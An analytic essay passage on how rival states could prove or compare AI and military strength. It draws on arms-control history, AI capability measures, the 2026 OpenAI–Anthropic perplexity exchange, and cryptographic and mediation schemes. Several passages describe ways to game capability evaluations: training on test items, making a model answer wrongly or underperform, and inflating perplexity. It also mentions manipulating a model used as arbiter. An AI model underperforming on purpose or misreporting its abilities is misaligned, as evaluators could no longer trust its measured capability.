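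Their first case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials nevertheless inferred from his resistance that he was hiding weapons, as the unravelling argument recommends. They were wrong because Iraq had another reason for secrecy.

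Historians disagree about how much this reason mattered. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their subordinates and saw little chance of getting sanctions lifted, whether they revealed more or kept denying everything. On that account too, Iraq would have gained little by being open.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed how few weapons it had in stock, which the navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned this, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials also worried that inspections would show Japan how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

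The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which lasted until 2019, is Coe and Vaynman's best evidence that the problem can be solved. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would expose secrets such as stealth technology. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

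Comparing the two rounds of talks on the same missiles is more convincing than a list of failed treaties, but other things had changed between the rounds besides the inspection plan. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow, and the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals were mostly hiding incompetence. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from political change at home, such as a new leader, can itself make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

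Proving military strength to a rival is harder than proving compliance with a weapons ban. A sensor can answer the yes-or-no question of whether a missile is banned without revealing much else. How well a weapon would perform in a war is a matter of degree, and the details that would convince a rival are often the ones that would help it prepare. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that states could verify a ban on superintelligence because a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but verifying a ban would not show either state how strong the other's existing systems are.

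### Naval ratios that fixed relative strength

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came closer than any other agreement discussed here to settling who was stronger. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their capital ships, mainly battleships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. The American delegation had proposed basing the ratios on the fleets the powers already had, including ships under construction.

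None of the powers had to stage a demonstration, because everyone could see the ships. The treaty required members to tell each other when they began to build a replacement and how large it would be, but it did not provide for inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that officials in London, Washington and Paris all thought it nearly impossible to hide a battleship under construction, because spies and newspapers would reveal it years before it was ready. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers.

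The powers could see each other's fleets, but not how far Japan would compromise. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, and accepted 60 only after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific. The United States knew that Tokyo would accept 60 if pressed, because American codebreakers had read Japanese telegrams.

The treaty restrained spending on battleships for more than a decade, while other kinds of arms continued to grow. Japan then decided it no longer wanted the ratio and gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Five years later, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The ratio reflected a balance of power that everyone could observe in 1922, but it could not bind a state that expected to do better without it.

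### Demonstrations that checked compliance

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and American officials suspected that some Soviet tests exceeded the limit. The two governments also disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and record how fast the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviets preferred to measure seismic waves.

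Each side therefore invited the other's scientists to a test. Soviet scientists brought their instruments to Nevada in August, and Americans took theirs to Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. The two governments had agreed in advance on the methods and the approximate size of the explosions. The experiment helped them agree on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. Both countries had stopped testing by the end of 1992, so they made little use of the new rules.

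The experiment answered a narrow technical question using methods that both sides had tried out together, which makes it a useful model for rivals who disagree about how to measure AI. It did not show who would win a nuclear war, but neither side needed it to.

States in Europe and North America first adopted the Vienna Document, a set of rules for military openness, in 1990 and later revised it. The first participating state to deploy a new type of major weapon in Europe, such as a tank or combat aircraft, must demonstrate it to representatives of all the others within a year. The host decides the programme, so it can show the equipment without revealing how well it would perform in battle. These demonstrations make new weapons less of a surprise, but they don't show whose forces are stronger, and the document doesn't limit how many weapons a state may have.

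The document is politically but not legally binding. In February 2022, Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near the border. Russia did not answer and invaded later that month. It has since stopped taking part in the exchange of military information. A state planning an attack has the most to hide, so it is the least likely to honour a promise of openness.

New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It also required each to exhibit any new type of missile to the other's inspectors, so that they could confirm its technical features and recognise it later. In November 2019, Russia used this procedure to show American inspectors the Avangard, a manoeuvrable glide vehicle that a missile releases at very high speed. Russia put the weapon into service the following month.

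The exhibition helped the United States identify the Avangard and count it under the treaty. It did not include a flight, so it could not show the weapon's accuracy or its ability to evade defences, which would matter most in a war. Russia could therefore let its rival examine one of its most advanced weapons without losing much military advantage.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* recounts that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

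## Demonstrating AI capability without giving it away

When Russia exhibited the Avangard, American inspectors could examine a physical object. There is much less to examine in an AI system because it consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a state that wants to prove its strength in AI must show something else, such as its computers, test scores or answers to hard problems.

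The rival then has to judge what the evidence means for a war, which depends partly on whether the armed forces can use the systems. For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security experts and leaders, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. The measures below do not capture adoption.

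### Computing power

Computing power is the easiest part of AI capability to observe from outside. An analyst can estimate how much went into a model by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the length of the training run. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Satellite pictures, electricity use and sales records help a rival guess the number of chips.

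A state could inflate the estimate by leaving new data centres half empty, or lower it by renting chips abroad. It could also disguise what it uses the chips for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and they expect some companies to relabel such work to avoid the limit. Their definition therefore counts doubtful cases as capability work. A state that wanted to look weak could relabel its capability work in the same way.

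Even an accurate chip count can mislead, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated these gains at about sixfold a year. If A has three times as many chips as B, but B's methods are a year ahead, B's chips can do twice as much as A's. In December 2026, the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). An outsider who overestimates the computing power used to train a model of known ability also underestimates how efficient its developer's methods are.

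Computing power is a better guide to how many copies of a model a state can run at once. The number of copies could matter a great deal in a war, but Pruet and colleagues list its effect on military advantage among the main open questions.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they become less useful as scores approach the maximum. When MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. A model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors.

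The research group Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). If two governments spent a year negotiating over a test, both their models might get nearly everything right by the time they agreed.

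The Epoch Capabilities Index helps with this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so analysts can compare models that took different tests. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The index still needs new benchmarks as old ones saturate, and new ones are becoming harder to make. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

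A state can inflate its model's test score by training the model on the test questions. It can lower the score by telling the model to get some answers wrong or by giving it less time to think. Pruet and colleagues point out that models can often solve problems with a lot of computing power that they cannot solve with a little, so the same model may look weak or strong depending on how much computing power its owner uses for the test.

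Most benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics and programming, which are only loosely related to warfare. Hacking tests are more relevant, but a model that breaks into a practice network may fail against a network defended by a rival's best engineers, and the rival will know this when it reads the score.

### Problems that the rival sets

A rival that suspects cheating can write the test problems itself. Factoring suits this well because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on that difficulty.

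1. B picks two large primes at random, multiplies them and keeps the primes secret.
2. B sends A the product, with a deadline.
3. A finds the primes by whatever method it has and returns them.
4. B multiplies them and checks that the result is the number it sent.

In a small example, B sends A the number 8,633, A returns its prime factors, 89 and 97, and anyone with a calculator can confirm the answer. B learns nothing about A's method except roughly how long it took. A doesn't have to give anyone access to its models or computers, and because the number is new, A can't have started working on it early.

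For scale, the largest number of this kind that anyone has publicly factored without knowing its primes is RSA-896, a 270-digit (896-bit) challenge number. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored it on 19 September 2026 with Claude's help, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The record had stood at 829 bits from 2020 until that month, when people using AI coding agents broke it twice. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines, so the result is evidence of engineering skill and spare computing power more than of new mathematics.

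The usual formula for the best publicly known method implies that factoring a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, and a 2,048-bit number tens of billions of times as much. A state that returned the factors of a 2,048-bit number would therefore prove that it had something extraordinary, such as a far better method or a large quantum computer. But as with a surprise weapon, revealing the discovery would destroy much of its value. The rival would immediately start replacing RSA, although the state could still read messages it had recorded earlier.

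A correct answer proves only a minimum level of ability. A state that factors an 896-bit number may be able to factor a much larger one and prefer not to say so. If it returns nothing, its rival can't tell whether it failed or held back. Suppose, as before, that A's chance of winning a war is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and that only the two stronger types could meet the deadline. If A succeeds, B can rule out 0.4 but can't distinguish 0.6 from 0.8. B could set a harder problem, but the strongest A might fail it on purpose. The unravelling argument implies that B should treat failure as weakness, but it holds only if a strong A would lose nothing by succeeding. A state can therefore use such problems to correct a rival that underestimates its AI, but not to reassure one that overestimates it.

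The two primes also don't show that an AI found them, and few wars would be decided by factoring. B would learn more by asking A to break into a copy of B's own military network. But B would have to hand over the copy, and if A succeeded, B would know there was a flaw to look for. States are likely to be reluctant to set or solve the most informative problems for similar reasons.

### The 2026 exchange on perplexity

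In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about how competitors should measure each other's AI. The argument was about perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers build a language model in two main stages, and perplexity measures only the first. In that stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and software rewards it for success.

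To take the measurement, developers give the model a text that it did not see in training and record the probability that it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. Lower figures are better.

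On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed perplexity as a shared measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the data as covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

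Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

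Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that a limit based on loss had three drawbacks. Kaplan's first objection was that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from Faisal.

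| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped it and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have different scores (130, 133 and 140) at nearly identical losses.

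Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from work done after pretraining, so a rival that judged the company by perplexity alone would have wrongly thought it had made no progress.

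凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, explains the second drawback, which is that developers can make the figure look worse without weakening the model. For example, a developer could scale down all the model's probabilities by 5 per cent and spread the remainder evenly over every possible token. The model's top-ranked answers would stay the same, but its loss would rise by about 0.05. If OpenAI's scale uses natural logarithms, that would hide around four months of progress at the 2026 rate, or more than two years at the earlier rate. A state that wanted to look stronger could improve its figure by training its model on the test text.

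Zach Stein-Perlman and Davidmanheim disagree somewhat about how serious this is. In a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Stein-Perlman thought it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be simple but thought most other plausible measures were easier to game.

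Kaplan's third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. This objection matters less to two states that only want to compare their strength, but it would matter if they later agreed on limits.

Loss figures from different developers are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 170. Their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, so the second looks much better. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead would give both models the same figure. The two companies also used different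 test texts, so Kaplan warned readers to compare only the shapes of the two curves. States would need a common test text that was in neither side's training data, which is hard to guarantee when the models were trained on most of the internet.

The exchange shows that competitors can disclose something meaningful at a disadvantage they can tolerate. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but published them anyway. Anthropic responded with its own curve 12 days later. Neither company gave away its methods. However, both are American and under public pressure to slow down, and neither was preparing for a war with the other.

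Perplexity is the weakest of the four measures as a guide to military strength. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but cannot predict what they will be. A general who learned that a rival's loss had fallen to 0.69 would know even less about which capabilities to prepare for.

Kaplan would rather combine three other measures: a capability score taken after all training has finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check them. This would give a more complete picture, which would make it harder to share with an enemy.

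### Comparing secrets without revealing them

Inspectors could settle many of these doubts by examining a rival's laboratories, but they would see more than the rival could safely reveal. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into both a country's military secrets and its economic ones.

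Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem since 1982, when Andrew Yao asked in *Protocols for Secure Computations* how two millionaires could find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. Suppose A and B each have an AI score from 1 to 10. One version of the solution uses locked boxes.

1. A numbers ten boxes and puts a slip in each. The slip in box 7, for example, reads "yes" if A's score is at least 7 and "no" if it is lower.
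2. B, whose score is 6, secretly chooses box 6 and opens it. The other boxes are destroyed unopened.
3. The slip tells B whether A's score is at least 6, and B announces the answer.

A never finds out which box B chose, and B sees only one slip. In practice, encryption replaces the boxes and ensures that B can open only one. Later versions can carry out any calculation on two sets of secrets, and they are already practical enough for simple sums. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft et al., 2009) describes how Danish farmers used a related method in 2008 to trade sugar beet contracts without disclosing their bids.

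The method keeps the scores private but does not verify them. A state with a score of 4 can enter 9, so the method does not reduce the motive to exaggerate that Fearon identified. Repeated comparisons also leak information, since four well-chosen comparisons are enough to identify a score between 1 and 10.

Zero-knowledge proofs guard against false claims by letting one party prove a statement without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced them in the 1980s in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. Suppose A wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again, and A says whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, A could only guess, and would have about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. The friend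 becomes convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is which colour.

In a test of AI, A would first publish a digital fingerprint of its model, which commits A to specific weights without disclosing them. B would then send its questions. A would return the model's answers with a proof that the fingerprinted model produced them, so A could not secretly use human experts or switch to another model. A could still have trained the model to do badly, so this proof, too, establishes only a minimum for the model's capability.

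These proofs take a long time to compute. The method in *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove that one calculation by a model with 13 billion weights was correct. The largest models have around a hundred times as many weights and may perform thousands of such calculations to answer one hard question. The method is usable for a small model or a few sample answers, but in work published by 2025 it was still far too slow for a full examination of a leading model.

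Trusted hardware is much faster. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and then sign a statement of what they ran. A could load its encrypted model and B its encrypted test, and only the score would come out. Companies already sell such chips for AI. But Chuang and colleagues, in *TEE.fail* (2025), used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems. With those keys, a cheat could forge the signed statement. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a state would have if it tested its model in its own building. China would also have to trust chips that American companies designed.

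In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways for states to verify such agreements, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. Using several together would make up for weaknesses in any one of them. Baker and colleagues also found that some of the technology did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to break it.

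*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov et al., 2025) proposes using an AI model as the trusted third party. Both sides would agree on a model, run it in isolation and give it their private information. The model would return only an answer in an agreed form, such as "A", "B" or "too close to call", and the system would then erase everything. This could handle questions that nobody can write down as a formula, such as judging who would win a war from both sides' test reports and war plans.

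Such a model offers no mathematical guarantee. Shumailov and colleagues showed that existing models could solve some simple textbook problems in this way, but judging a war is far harder. The model might make mistakes or be biased towards the country that trained it. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate leading models with clever inputs, and each side would have a strong incentive to try. The two sides would also need trusted hardware to be sure that the model was isolated, so weaknesses in the chips would still be a problem.

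Human evaluators are the only third parties already doing this kind of work at the leading companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers studied confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

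Readers have to take the conclusions of METR's assessment partly on trust, which may be acceptable if they consider METR honest and independent. But Beijing and Washington are each unlikely to trust an organisation from the other country to assess that country's AI, and they have no evaluator that both would let into their laboratories.

### Whether proof of a lead would provoke an attack

Even a perfect demonstration might be a mistake, because proof of a lead could provoke a preventive war. Sarah Kreps and colleagues disagree among themselves about this danger. Kreps thinks the main threat is a long period of ambiguity, because states that don't know each other's abilities are more likely to miscalculate, and she suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising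 its nuclear deterrent.

Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AI could ever enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, even when they are wrong.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest a way to think about the risk. They study how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. Reassuring a rival is easier if it doubts that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use one against it. Suppose a rival gives each of these three claims a probability of one half, assuming the earlier ones are true. It then sees a one-in-eight chance of destruction. If a demonstration removed the first two doubts, that chance would rise to one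 in two. A rival that expected to succeed in a preventive war, but to lose 30% of everything it values, would accept the one-in-eight risk but attack to avoid the one-in-two risk.

The demonstration would therefore have to come with credible promises about how the state would use its AI in future, which are much harder to make. Without them, showing strength is safest when the two sides are close in capability and the balance between them is steady. A demonstration can then correct a rival's overconfidence without making the rival think it is running out of time to act.

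Secrecy doesn't remove the danger, because rivals draw conclusions anyway. Patell and Guest cite research showing that when the company Google DeepMind mastered the board game Go with its program AlphaGo, Chinese military analysts repeatedly treated the achievement as a sign of American state power. OpenAI intended its perplexity curve, which shows progress accelerating sevenfold, for other developers, but the Chinese government can also read it.

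Tools for comparing secrets have this problem too. A procedure that reveals only which side is ahead still reveals the fact most likely to frighten the side that is behind. The two states could agree that it would report a result only if they were nearly equal, but then both could infer from the lack of a report that they were not.

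## Arbitration and mediation

Rivals that are afraid to reveal their strength to each other can take their dispute to a third party instead. In arbitration, they agree beforehand to accept the third party's decision, called an award. In mediation, the third party only carries messages and suggests terms, which either side may reject. Arbitration is a full substitute for war because an award decides who gets what, whereas mediation helps the two sides bargain. In practice the difference is smaller, because no arbitrator can force a powerful state to obey an award.

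### How an arbitration runs

Two states consent to arbitration by signing an agreement that sets out the question, how to choose the arbitrators and the rules they must apply. The governments word the question carefully because the loser can reject an award on the ground that the arbitrators answered a different question.

Each side usually names one or two arbitrators to a panel of three or five, and the sides agree on the rest or let an outsider pick them. The states can instead go to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague, which has 15 permanent judges. Both sides then submit written arguments and evidence, reply to each other and argue their case at hearings. The arbitrators may appoint experts or visit the site. They decide by majority and give their reasons, and the loser can reopen the award only on narrow grounds, such as the discovery of a decisive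 new fact.

Compliance with a judgment of the International Court of Justice depends on the losing state. The UN Charter lets the Security Council enforce the court's judgments, but the United States and China can each veto any attempt. In 1986 the court ruled against the United States for backing rebels in Nicaragua and mining Nicaraguan harbours, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. The United States had by then withdrawn its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted that jurisdiction generally. Except under particular treaties, an arbitration between them would need new consent from both.

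### Why no third party can guarantee peace

A third party looks most useful when each side has private information about its strength. Suppose each side is either strong or weak and knows only its own type. A strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.8, sides of the same type have even chances, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong side therefore expects 0.7 from fighting a weak rival and 0.4 from fighting another strong one. If it thinks its rival is strong with probability 0.6, it expects 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52 from war.

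A procedure that never ends in war has to give the weak type of each side the same average share as the strong type. If claiming to be strong brought a larger share, weak sides would claim it too, since they wouldn't risk war by doing so. Strong sides refuse anything below 0.52 of the prize, so each side must get at least 0.52 on average, whatever its type. The two shares would then add up to at least 1.04, which is more than the whole prize, so no such procedure is possible in this case.

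Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, proved the general result. Let W be the value that the strongest possible type of each side places on war. Some procedure can guarantee peace if and only if

W(A) + W(B) ≤ 1

The limit applies even to a binding contract if each side knows its own strength when it decides whether to sign. No agreement can therefore rule out war unless war would destroy enough of the prize. If war would destroy more than half, both sides will always prefer an equal split to fighting.

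Peace is easier to guarantee when each side is more likely to be strong, because a strong side then expects a harder fight. If the probability of a strong rival rises from 0.6 to 0.7 in the example, war is worth only 0.49 to a strong side, so both sides will accept half.

States can also walk out of a procedure after learning something from it. Fey and Ramsay include this possibility in their model in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, and find the same limit for every voluntary procedure, however many rounds of talks or mediators it involves. But the limit depends heavily on what the private information is about. If both sides know that A would win with probability 0.6, and only the costs of war are private, an arbitrator can propose giving A 0.6 of what is in dispute and B 0.4. Both prefer that to war, whatever their costs.

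Even so, A might not agree to arbitrate. In the earlier example where A did not know B's costs, an ultimatum was worth 0.74 to A on average, which is 0.14 more than A would get from arbitration. Fey and Ramsay show that a peaceful procedure exists, but the side with the better bargaining position may not choose it.

With AI, the harder kind of uncertainty is likely to dominate, because rivals will disagree about what their systems can do. Fey and Ramsay (2008), in *Mechanism design goes to war*, showed that a third party cannot restore guaranteed peace by penalizing bluffs, for instance by taking part of the prize from any state that claims to be strong, because a state that really is strong would rather fight than accept the penalty. A subsidy can restore guaranteed peace. In the example, an outsider who added 0.04 to the prize could give both sides the 0.52 they require. A superpower might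 do that for two small states, but it is hard to think of anyone rich enough to do it for the United States and China.

### How a mediator can match an arbitrator

A third party that cannot rule out war may still make it less likely. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares the best that three procedures could achieve: an arbitrator with the power to enforce awards, a mediator without that power, and direct talks. The table below shows the results of applying the paper's formulas to the example, with a first row added for the case without any talks. Two weak sides always divide the prize equally.

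| Procedure | A strong side meets a weak one | Two strong sides meet | Overall risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 0.7 to the strong side | Always fight | 36% |
| Direct talks | 0.7 to the strong side | Fight 5 times in 6 | 30% |
| Mediator | 0.7 to the strong side two times in three, otherwise 0.5 | Fight 5 times in 9 | 20% |
| Arbitrator with enforcement | 0.63 to the strong side | Fight 5 times in 9 | 20% |

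Some war has to remain because it deters lying. A weak side that claims to be strong will sometimes get a larger share from another weak side, but it will sometimes meet a strong rival and fight a war it would probably lose. With either a mediator or an arbitrator, these two effects cancel out, so a weak side averages 0.42 whether it lies or not.

The arbitrator needs force to uphold the award of 0.63. A strong side that receives this award can infer that its rival is weak, and war against a weak rival is worth 0.7. The award is therefore below the bargaining range and does not meet the condition for a self-enforcing verdict.

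The mediator solves this by withholding information. It proposes an equal split to some mixed pairs and to some pairs of strong sides, so a strong side that hears this proposal doesn't know which kind of pair it is in. Its rival is weak with probability one-third, which makes war worth ⅓ × 0.7 + ⅔ × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as the mediator's offer, so it gains nothing by fighting. In direct talks, a weak side that admits its weakness also reveals it to its rival. It therefore has more to lose from honesty, and more war between strong sides is needed to keep it from claiming to be strong.

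For this to work, the mediator must favour neither side, keep every confidence and, when both sides are strong, end the talks more than half the time, even though there is a deal both would accept. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator that cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. Their model also ends once the two sides accept, whereas a real strong side that agreed to an equal split may learn a year later that its rival was weak, and it would then expect 0.7 from war. Between states that spy on each other as heavily as the United States and China, a peace that depends on one side staying ignorant of the other's strength may not last.

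Mediation's advantage over direct negotiation did not appear in the laboratory either. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had pairs of subjects negotiate over a prize, either directly or through a computer that followed the best possible mediation strategy. The subjects knew exactly what the computer would do with their messages. They were more willing to admit weakness to it than to each other, as the theory predicts, but they fought about as often with the computer as without it.

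One reason, in the example, is that a strong side offered an equal split expects to do equally well by accepting or fighting. If even a few weak sides lie, the rival is a little more likely to be weak than the calculation assumed, and fighting becomes the better choice. Casella and colleagues found that subjects lost little by departing from the best strategy. Two-thirds of the weak ones lost no more than 5 per cent of their earnings this way, but small errors by many people added up to considerably more conflict.

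States still use mediators often. Hörner and colleagues cite a count in which third parties mediated 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46 per cent of those after 1990. Real mediators may help in ways the model leaves out, for example by offering aid or giving a leader an excuse to back down.

### How peace talks can encourage arming

The models so far assume that each side's strength is fixed before talks begin. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) adds an earlier stage in which each side secretly decides whether to arm. War is then partly a punishment for arming, so anything that makes war less likely also reduces that punishment.

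Suppose that arming costs a state 0.14 of the prize. Without talks, each side arms with probability 0.6, and war breaks out when both have armed, which happens 36 per cent of the time. If the two sides can talk directly before they bargain, armed pairs fight less often, so arming becomes more attractive and more states do it. The probability of arming rises until an armed state again faces a 60 per cent risk of war, the level at which arming is no better than staying weak. Since more states are then armed, the overall risk of war is higher than it was without talks. It would be 39 per cent if the probability of arming rose to 0.65.

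The confidential mediator avoids this. It improves the terms for weak sides but not for strong ones, which makes staying weak more attractive. In the example, each side arms with probability 0.53 and the risk of war falls to about 25 per cent. The warning about direct talks holds only when arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive, and both results assume that arming is secret. Rivals can partly observe data centres being built, so the model fits hidden advances in AI methods better than it fits the race for chips.

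### Britain pays for the *Alabama*

During the American Civil War, British shipyards built several warships for the Confederacy, although Britain was neutral. The most destructive, the *Alabama*, captured or sank more than 60 Union merchant ships. After the war, the United States demanded compensation. Senator Charles Sumner argued that Britain also owed money for prolonging the war, a claim that could have amounted to billions of dollars. Some Americans suggested taking Canada as payment.

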